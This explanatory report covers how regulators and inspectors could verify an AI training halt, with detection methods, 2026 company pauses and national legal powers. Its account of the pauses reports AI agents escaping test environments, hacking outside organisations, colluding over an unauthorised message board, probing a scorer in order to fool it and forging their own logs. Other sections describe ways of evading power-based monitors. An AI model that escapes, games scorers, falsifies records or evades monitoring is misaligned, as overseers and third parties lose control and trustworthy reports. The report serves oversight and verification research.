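# Who can check that AI training has stopped: national regulators and international inspectors

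## What has to be checked when AI training stops

A training halt is an ordered or agreed stop to the computation that produces new or stronger artificial intelligence (AI) models. Existing models may keep running during a halt. AI companies voluntarily paused some of their training in 2026. Researchers have also drafted treaties for a worldwide halt, including *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), but no treaty in force provides for inspections of a halt.

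A national regulator or an international inspector may check whether a halt is real. A national regulator oversees companies under its own country's law (or, in the case of the European Commission, EU law). An international inspector examines a country's compliance on behalf of a treaty body or another government. What they have to check depends on how training works and what the halt still allows.

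### Training runs and FLOP

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. During a training run, a program feeds the model batches of examples, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce that error, repeating this cycle for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model to get answers, without changing the numbers. Models among the most capable of their time are called frontier models, and they come from the largest training runs.

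Developers train AI models on AI chips, which are specialised processors such as Nvidia's H100. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The total FLOP used in training measures the size of the run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or data centre. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers this threshold too static for a field where training totals have doubled about every six months.

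Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 operations in a practical time takes thousands of chips. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so one chip would need 10^10 seconds, or more than 300 years. Ten thousand would need under twelve days at that peak speed, and rather longer in practice, because real runs do not sustain it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, accordingly define large-scale use as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. They add that frontier projects were already nearing hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025.

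The chips also have to work in step. In each cycle, every chip computes its share, then all of them exchange results before the next cycle can begin, so the whole run waits for the slowest chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how power use rises during the computing and falls during the exchange, about once a second. Inference has no such shared cycle, because users' requests join and leave the queue all the time.

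### Why permitted inference complicates the check

A complete shutdown of a data centre is fairly easy to check. An operator can cut the power from a single point, and the checker then only has to make sure that it stays off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats complete shutdown as the fallback that stays reliable when every other form of monitoring leaves doubt. The paper covers technical feasibility and sets aside commercial objections, which would be considerable because a shutdown also ends every service that the chips were providing.

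A halt that allows inference is harder to check than a complete shutdown. Most chips that run AI can also train it, according to the *Summary* of checking methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, so busy servers don't show whether an operator is complying. The checker has to continuously monitor what the chips are computing, because an operator can slip in training between periods of inference. The developer's code and model weights would be the best evidence, but they are also what the developer most wants to protect. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this the trade-off between transparency and security. It rates rules on data-centre computation as impossible to verify today but verifiable after about five years of serious effort.

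Limiting the connections between chips could make checking easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests grouping chips in sets of, say, 128, with fast links inside each set and very slow links out of it. The slow links could carry text answers but not the much larger exchanges of data that a large training run needs. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing equipment would suffice, though somebody would still have to inspect the cabling.

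### One developer, or all of them

When a halt covers one developer in one country, the checker knows which company to inspect, and that company's government has authority over its premises and staff. MIRI says domestic companies tend to be less adversarial and less willing to break laws, so some of the tools designed for treaties would be overkill in this case.

A worldwide halt on all frontier developers would cover companies that answer to rival governments, and a government may itself be hiding the training. The checker therefore cannot rely on a usual assumption of computer security, that at least one of the chip designer, the manufacturer, the cloud provider and the customer can be trusted. Baker and colleagues assume that a determined state could make all of them collude.

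Fast detection also matters more as a pause goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival powers that agree to pause, where each can monitor the other at a cost and each can advance in secret. As computing capacity grows during the pause, a secret project needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, so the other side has less time to respond after discovering it. In Gan's worked example, cooperation holds through month 18.9. That figure depends on the example's assumptions, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact figure. A correct finding that arrives late may be worthless to a government that has kept its own chips idle.

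### Six checking tasks

Either kind of halt breaks down into the same six tasks.

1. Counting declared chips. A company declares 20,000 AI chips at one site. The checker compares the list with the serial numbers in the racks and makes sure that no chip leaves afterwards.
2. Checking their use. The company states that all 20,000 chips are answering customers' questions. The checker looks for training among them, for instance a run that starts each night when customers are few.
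3. Checking laboratory work, meaning staff, code and experiments. A reviewer reads the changes that researchers made to the company's code during the halt and finds a new training method, which they had tried out on a handful of chips.
4. Searching for undeclared activity: any site, stock or operation that the declaration should have listed and did not. A warehouse in another town holds 5,000 chips that the company bought through a subsidiary.
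5. Compelling evidence and punishing breaches. The company refuses to hand over a month of computing records, and an authority fines it for every day of delay.
6. Convincing outsiders that the finding is true. A regulator in one country reports that its companies have stopped, and a rival government must decide whether to keep its own companies idle on the strength of that report.

Success at one task does not make up for failure at another. Baker and colleagues note that a rational cheat will choose the route least likely to be discovered, so the whole arrangement is roughly as strong as its weakest part. For example, a perfect count of declared chips would not reveal undeclared chips in a warehouse.

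The search for hidden computing capacity is probably the weak part of verification. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller firms and unknown owners. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location is not always known. Satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, the demand of some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden capacity is the first check to fail as the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

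Research is also hard to check because good ideas can come from small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers found about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Nobody has a reliable way to find every cluster of that size. Larger experiments are easier to notice, and researchers who want to push the frontier eventually need them because many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one. Existing models can also increasingly reason through research ideas and write the code for experiments, so a developer that has stopped every training run may still be using inference to prepare the next one. Whoever writes the terms of a halt has to decide whether to forbid this, and checkers need to know the decision before they start.

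Compelling cooperation overlaps with detecting violations. Baker and colleagues treat punishment as a later step, separate from checking, but they observe that authorities could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate. A company that refuses then faces consequences even if the missing records would have shown no violation.

### What the checker needs

To carry out the six tasks, a checker needs the legal power to compel cooperation, physical access, and credibility with those who must act on the finding. A checker can have one of these without the others. For example, a subpoena is a legal order to produce evidence or testimony, but it does not by itself give the checker physical access or credibility.

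Suppose a developer claims to have stopped training, and a national regulator orders it to hand over computing records, have its engineers testify under oath and open its data centre, with penalties for refusal. The company complies. Officials inspect the building, read the records, question the staff and find no training. The regulator has had all the legal power and access it could want, and its statement that it found no training may be enough for the country's own legislature.

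A rival government may not believe a national regulator's finding that training has stopped, even if the finding is accurate. The regulator belongs to a state that gains if its companies secretly pull ahead, and the rival's own experts have neither seen the records nor met the engineers. Publishing the evidence would help, but it might reveal the company's methods or state secrets. Scher sees the same difficulty with search warrants and suggests that the bodies issuing them would probably have to be international, partly to avoid "lax self-policing". Scher also sees the opposite danger, overreach by foreign authorities. One possible safeguard is an international judge whom the host country has agreed to.

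*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system with limited inside information. At the highest, they verify continuously, look for active deception and understand the company's computing hardware, which provides what the paper calls "treaty-grade" confirmation. The lowest level might satisfy a customer choosing a supplier, but a government deciding whether to hold back its own industry would want something near the highest.

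### The tools

The surveys of 2025 and 2026 largely agree on the methods available, although these differ a good deal in readiness.

Physical counts need the least new technology. Inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin at once if inspectors were allowed in. But inspectors who visit only the giant facilities could miss a large training run, because several sites of around 5,000 chips each may be able to share one over long-distance links.

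Logs record what the chips have done. Existing rules rely on the training totals that companies report, and Ansari finds that none of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom has set up an independent technical way to confirm them. One remedy is to rerun random portions of the logged work on chips that both sides trust and check whether the results match. A cheater might forge results for work that never took place, so the method needs further testing against forgery.

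Checkers can also compare the chip-hours available with those used for verified work. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified work accounts for 6.9 million, the remaining 300,000 equal more than 400 chips running all month, and the checker has to judge whether that could hide a violation. Chips that meter their own work would make this comparison more exact, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

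Power sensors outside the operator's control can detect training by its regular cycles of power use. In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate and a meter taking only two readings a second. The best disguise they found, extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle, concealed up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way, and in small-scale tests the disguise required 93 to 267% more computation for the same result. All the power traces came from a model of a data centre, so the method's performance in a real one is still largely unknown, and other machinery with similar power cycles could cause false alarms there.

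*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports measurements from real hardware, though only from a single H200 chip running a small model. The method first records the chip's electric current during permitted work and afterwards flags anything that looks different. It found all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, the method is vulnerable during the first recording. In one test, adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one form of hidden training. The monitor raised no alarms on permitted work, so there was no visible sign of the problem. The method's reliability therefore depends on how well the first recording is supervised.

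States can monitor a site from outside the building, without the host's permission, using their own satellites, sensors and intelligence services. In arms control these are known as national technical means. They can reveal construction and power supply, but Harack and colleagues consider them of limited use for learning what a computer is calculating.

People remain the most available source of evidence. Interviewers can look for inconsistencies between accounts, and whistleblower schemes can offer anonymity, money or, in the case of treaties, asylum. Large projects involve many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But Baker and colleagues also say it is unclear how reliable interviews and whistleblower schemes are, because a violator could limit knowledge of the training to a small,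 loyal and closely watched group. This would be easier if AI systems took over most of the engineering, because fewer people would know enough to inform inspectors.

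## The company pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. On 30 July, OpenAI's rival Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also entered real computer systems without permission during tests. Both companies then paused parts of their training. These pauses are the closest real examples to a training halt, although no government ordered them and each covered only part of a company's work.

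Most of the pauses concerned reinforcement learning (RL), a late stage of training in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and a program adjusts it based on each attempt's score. Agents can use tools during RL, so a badly sealed environment may let them reach outside systems. RL is also hard to check because much of the computation consists of running the model to produce attempts, which resembles inference. It is therefore probably harder to pick out among customers' requests than a training run with a regular power cycle.

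### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI told reporters about the pause on 18 August and explained it the same day in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said it had stopped RL for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had restarted that run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

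During the pause, OpenAI kept running smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its new safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and customer products also continued.

Outsiders knew only what OpenAI told them about its two-week pause. The company did not give the start or end date, identify the runs it had stopped or say how many chips stood idle. Without those details, even someone with full access to the computing records would have struggled to know which entries to check. The US government was relying on the company too. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay its next model, Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

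### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). It had stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments on pre-release models for several weeks. An RL environment is a setting with tasks and a scoring rule. A developer can use many of them in one run, so Anthropic could withdraw the riskier ones without stopping RL altogether. During the pause, it built a classifier to detect attempts to escape the environment and added it to the training. Most RL had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review and others for an improved classifier.

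Anthropic also suspended tests of its pre-release models' hacking abilities, and in April it had frozen all changes to its RL environments for about a month. Neither step is a training halt, since tests do not train a model and a company can keep training in frozen environments. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, concludes that neither company fully paused. Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5.1, at about this time, but the commentator thinks the model had finished training well before. A release during a pause is therefore weak evidence that the company broke the pause.

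As with OpenAI, the evidence for the pause was the company's own post. Anthropic said it was planning an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, but that review would cover the incidents, not the pause.

### The September pause and its end

OpenAI's widest pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in a training run was supposed to do a search task using only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, and reached a public chatbot. An automatic shutdown failed to trigger, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

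OpenAI announced a wider pause on 25 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the company would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed the repair and tested the system further by attacking it. OpenAI left ChatGPT and the public API running, as the Chinese news site Qianlong reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) ("OpenAI pauses frontier model training again").

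A checker could read those terms in two ways. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, all training of the most capable models stopped. If it applies to the whole list, pre-training could have continued, because models learn from stored data at that stage and use no tools. News reports generally described a pause in training without making this distinction. When OpenAI later announced the restart, it mentioned RL and internal inference, which fits the second reading but does not prove it. An agreement between rival governments would have to define such a phrase precisely.

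OpenAI says the pause ended on 1 October. Reuters reported the restart on 23 October, in an article BNN Bloomberg published as *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had set teams of AI agents to attack its research environments, and some had escaped and reached the live internet through flaws that the company then fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from 20 September, but OpenAI stopped only the affected run at first and decided on the wider pause later. The wider pause lasted six days from its announcement.

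Such short pauses leave little time for an outside check. OpenAI's largest RL run restarted ten days after the company revealed that it was on hold, and the company disclosed its two-week pause only after it had ended. Similarly, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which describes how OpenAI cut off internal access to an earlier model built for long tasks, appeared after the company had restored some access. An inspector who learned of these events from the press would have had days to arrange access, or would have arrived too late. Reuters reported the RL run's restart 22 days after it happened, so a rival that had idled its own chips until that news would have lost three weeks.

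### What outsiders examined

Outside researchers examined the attack that led to the first pauses. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million entries from a message board that agents had set up without permission. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

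About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received hacking tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade them, so that they could fool it.

The investigators agreed seven questions with OpenAI, all about the agents and the attack. The questions covered a period that ended on 13 July and did not include whether training had stopped. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies. The investigators had no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems and had to request it.

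They found that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI said it had not intended for production, whereas the two-week August pause covered models the company intended to release. This may not have been a loophole, since OpenAI told the investigators that the research model was unavailable even to its own researchers. But a checker who looked only for the training named in the announcement would not have examined that model.

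The investigation also tested whether its collection of transcripts was complete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected, and later 1,196 that it found with a simple text search. The investigators picked 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the agent behind each one. From the matches, they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The test was possible because the board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately. Someone checking a training halt might compare computing logs with electricity records in the same way, provided that the company did not control both.

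AI agents can also falsify computing logs. In about 7% of the investigators' transcripts, agents had faked some of their actions, so that the record showed one command while the system ran another. The fakes the investigators found were small experiments, but they could not rule out better hidden ones. A checker who relies on a developer's logs therefore has to consider forgery by AI agents as well as by staff. The investigators also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

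OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* still objected to the terms and asked that investigators get the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates plane crashes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants deeper investigations, which could take weeks or months, into the causes of such behaviour.

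In October METR and Redwood published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but BNN Bloomberg reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

No outside party is known to have confirmed any of the pauses. METR and Redwood examined the agents and the monitoring, and the news reports are based on what the companies said.

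### Disclosure and delay

The companies volunteered damaging facts about themselves, which is some reason to believe them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI described at a security conference how its agents had broken out again, undetected, two days after staff cleaned up an earlier escape. The company's report on the attack also revealed warning signs from weeks before, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its past test runs, and Qianlong reports that two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic warned them. Lawmakers from both US parties responded by calling for new scrutiny of the industry.

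In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign. The article cautions that nothing guarantees either company will give itself enough time before moving on.

By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but only OpenAI could check whether the list was complete. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was prioritising cases by severity and that other companies would decide whether to disclose the vulnerabilities OpenAI's agents had found in their systems.

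Disclosure could also be slow. OpenAI knew in August about the breach of a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, a delay of at least ten days and possibly nearly six weeks. A delay that long would have outlasted the September pause.

A company's honesty about hacking is also limited evidence that it would be honest about training. A hacked organisation may find traces of the intrusion and go public, so the company responsible has a reason to disclose it first. A training run that continues during a pause has no outside victim who could discover it.

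### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators (outside experts who work inside a developer), and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. These pledges are voluntary, so the companies can withdraw them. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it rolled that promise back in February 2026, according to Axios.

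Embedded evaluators would be well suited to checking laboratory work, because they could read code, follow experiments and talk to staff every day. They could also check how the company uses its chips if it opened its computing records to them, which would be more access than the METR and Redwood investigators had. Counting the chips would require visits to data centres, some of which belong to other firms. Undeclared activity would be even harder to check. An evaluator might hear of a hidden project from an engineer, but would have no right to enter a building the company had not mentioned.

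Invited evaluators cannot compel evidence or punish anyone without legal authority, such as state audit laws or the powers of the Federal Trade Commission. Toner told NPR that voluntary auditors are "a little bit at the mercy of the company" (WBOI, *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*). She suggested that government should at least certify auditors and that laws could protect their access. Her interviewer raised the problem of auditors being paid by the company they check. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 of free access to its models.

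How convincing outsiders would find embedded evaluators depends on who receives their findings, and a promise of access does not determine who that is. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI reviewed a report before the public received it. A rival government would want to know who chose the evaluators and what the company removed from their findings.

The White House Accord of 29 September is clearer about who receives an outside auditor's findings. Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX are taking part. Israel National News lists their four commitments: internal cybersecurity controls, an internal team to verify the safeguards, independent assessments by an outside body, and an independent board committee to review those assessments and see that the company fixes any problems. The findings therefore go to the company's own directors, and the list includes no duty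 to report to the government or the public. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding".

At a later meeting, the companies and the administration's AI task force set dates for some of these steps. According to The Standard, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027. If a company hires its auditor on 31 December, the committee may have only a month of the auditor's work to review.

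Auditors working under the Accord examine model safety, including whether models enter digital systems in unexpected ways. Trump argued at the signing that the United States could not slow AI development for fear of falling behind China. An auditor would have no reason to check whether training had stopped unless the company asked.

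## Legal powers over one developer in the United States, the European Union and China

OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to disclose about their pauses in 2026. A national regulator may be able to demand documents, enter premises, test a model, order a stop or punish a false answer. The United States, the European Union and China each have some of these powers over AI developers, but none has an AI law that lets a regulator order a training halt and then inspect it.

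| Power | US state AI laws | US federal law | EU AI Act | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Set filings only | Yes, with a court's backing | Yes | Yes |
| Enter premises | No | With a court order, or under defence production law | No | Yes |
| Test a model | No | Only if a court orders it | Yes | Yes, before a public launch |
| Order a stop | No | A court can, but no court has done so for training | Sales of a model, not clearly its training | Public services, and some research |
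| Punish a false answer | Fines up to $1 million or $3 million | Prison or fines | Fines up to 3% of turnover | Fines, or loss of registration |

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference. They found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in verification and compliance.

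### American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, which all three define as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is ten times the European one, and the count includes any later reinforcement learning. Most duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws cover developers that train a frontier model even if they never release it, which makes them suitable for checking a training halt.

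According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the state's law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The law doesn't let officials enter a data centre, test a model or stop a training run.

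SB 53 forbids a developer from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework. A false claim to have paused training for safety reasons would probably count. But the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company could argue that its managers believed the claim. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill.

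The framework offers an indirect way to enforce a halt. If a developer's framework promised a pause under certain conditions and the developer kept training when those conditions were met, it would break the law in all three states once their framework rules apply. But the developer writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic, for example, withdrew its pause promise in February 2026.

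Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to New York's RAISE Act in March (MLex, *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law*, 2026), and they take effect on 1 January 2027 (BillTrack50, 2026). The amended text (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

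New York and Illinois both bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the laws list only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts as contents. Both also require the statement to include any other information the agency requires, so an agency might try to ask about chips and training runs. A developer could challenge such questions as going beyond the purpose of the filing. In Illinois, the penalty for failing to file or for leaving false information uncorrected is $1,000 a day.

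### Outside auditors under state law

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a summary by lawyers at the firm Skadden. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year.

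Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. But the developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and can forbid copying or note-taking.

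The audit covers compliance with the framework and related duties, so an auditor would check a training halt only if the developer had promised one in the framework. The developer sends the state a copy of the audit report, redacted to protect trade secrets or security. Officials can ask for the report, but the Act allows redactions in that copy too. An annual audit would also come too late to check a pause as short as those of 2026, unless the auditor went back through the records.

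Penalties match New York's, and only the state attorney general can sue for them. A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a forbidden false statement faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act gives officials no power to enter premises, test a model or order a halt.

Illinois also has a special whistleblower protection, but it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. It might not cover a technician who noticed that a supposedly idle cluster was training at night, although the state's general whistleblower law might. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections, which matters for a halt because contractors may run some of the equipment.

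California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire one. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving independent verification organisations. The law expressly says that developers need not use them, and Senator McNerney's office, which announced it, calls the framework voluntary. Helen Toner has suggested that government certify AI auditors, which is close to what the law sets up.

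The second law creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029. According to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may conduct audits the law covers, and the state can investigate auditors, remove them from the register or refer them to prosecutors. California will therefore have more power to investigate an auditor's conduct than SB 53 gives it to investigate a developer's training.

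### Federal powers in the United States

The United States has no federal statute written for frontier AI developers, so federal officials would have to use general powers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It can issue a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for documents, written answers or sworn testimony. If the company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the company risks punishment for contempt if it then defies the court.

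The FTC used this power against OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. Curi (2026) first reported the demands in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, and CBS News confirmed them with the commission in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered records of safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. On 26 October the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

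These demands concern possible harm to consumers, and no report says they ask whether training stopped during the pauses. The FTC could ask about this if it suspected a company of lying to its customers. It would then have to show that the lie was likely to affect customers' decisions, which is easier to argue for a false safety claim than for a false statement about idle chips. The first reported demands came three months after the July attack on Hugging Face, and none of the pauses lasted nearly that long.

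The FTC can't simply order a company to stop training, but it can ask a federal court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. To treat training as an unfair practice, it would have to show that the training causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A developer would object that a model still in training has no customers. The FTC could answer that agents in training have already broken into other organisations' systems. No court has settled this question.

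Past settlements with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) show how a stop might work. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete models that it had trained on users' photos. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to stop using facial recognition for five years and to accept outside assessments of its data security. Neither case involved a frontier model. Breaking an FTC order can bring a civil penalty of more than $50,000 per violation, and each day a company continues to disobey can count as a separate violation.

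The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies for national defence, lets the president require reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Act requiring developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A new order could restore the reporting requirement and might add inspections. It is less clear that the Act could be used to stop training, since its main purpose is to increase production.

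Federal criminal law makes lying riskier than the state AI laws do. A person who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency, or who lies under oath, can face up to five years in prison. Destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years, even if the person does it before an expected investigation begins. Individual managers and engineers can go to prison for these crimes.

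The FTC's independence is open to doubt. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* notes that its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force, which appears to focus more on American industry leadership than on regulation. But The News International reports that Ferguson has suggested developers should be liable when the agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack outsiders. A rival government could consider either fact in deciding whether to trust him.

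### The European Union

The AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, the power to enforce rules on general-purpose AI models, including frontier models. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission issued its first binding requests for information that month.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documents that developers must keep, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a serious risk at EU level. The AI Office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model) or by other technical means. A new test might show that a model had gained abilities since an earlier test, which would suggest further training,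 but the AI Office could not test a model it did not know existed.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict a model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. Article 94 gives the developer a right to respond, using a procedure from product safety law. The developer normally has at least ten working days to comment before a decision, though officials can shorten this in an emergency. Articles 91 to 94 don't let officials enter the developer's offices or data centres, although the Commission can enter the premises of large online platforms under the Digital Services Act.

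Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a required measure. The Commission can do so only if the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the company can challenge the fine in court.

No article of the EU AI Act clearly covers training that never leads to a product on the EU market. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototypes before release. An American developer could train a frontier model and use it only for its own research in the United States without that model falling under the Act.

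The law is less clear for a model that the developer intends to sell in Europe. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that the model will reach it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. Article 93 might therefore support an order to stop further training of a model already on the market, if the training itself created a serious risk. A developer would answer that the article's explicit power to stop something covers only the model's availability on the market. Neither reading would let the AI Office inspect the computing hardware afterwards.

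### China

China's rules focus on AI services offered to the public. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing from any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which works with the police and the industry, science and education ministries. During an inspection, officials can ask a provider to explain its training data and algorithms, and the provider must give them technical help. If a provider breaks the rules and doesn't correct the fault, officials can suspend its service.

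Like the EU Act, these measures don't cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China. The security assessment largely concerns what a model says and what data it learned from, so a successful filing reveals little about later training runs. A company that files false information can lose its registration and be fined, but the 2022 algorithm rules cap the fine at 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000.

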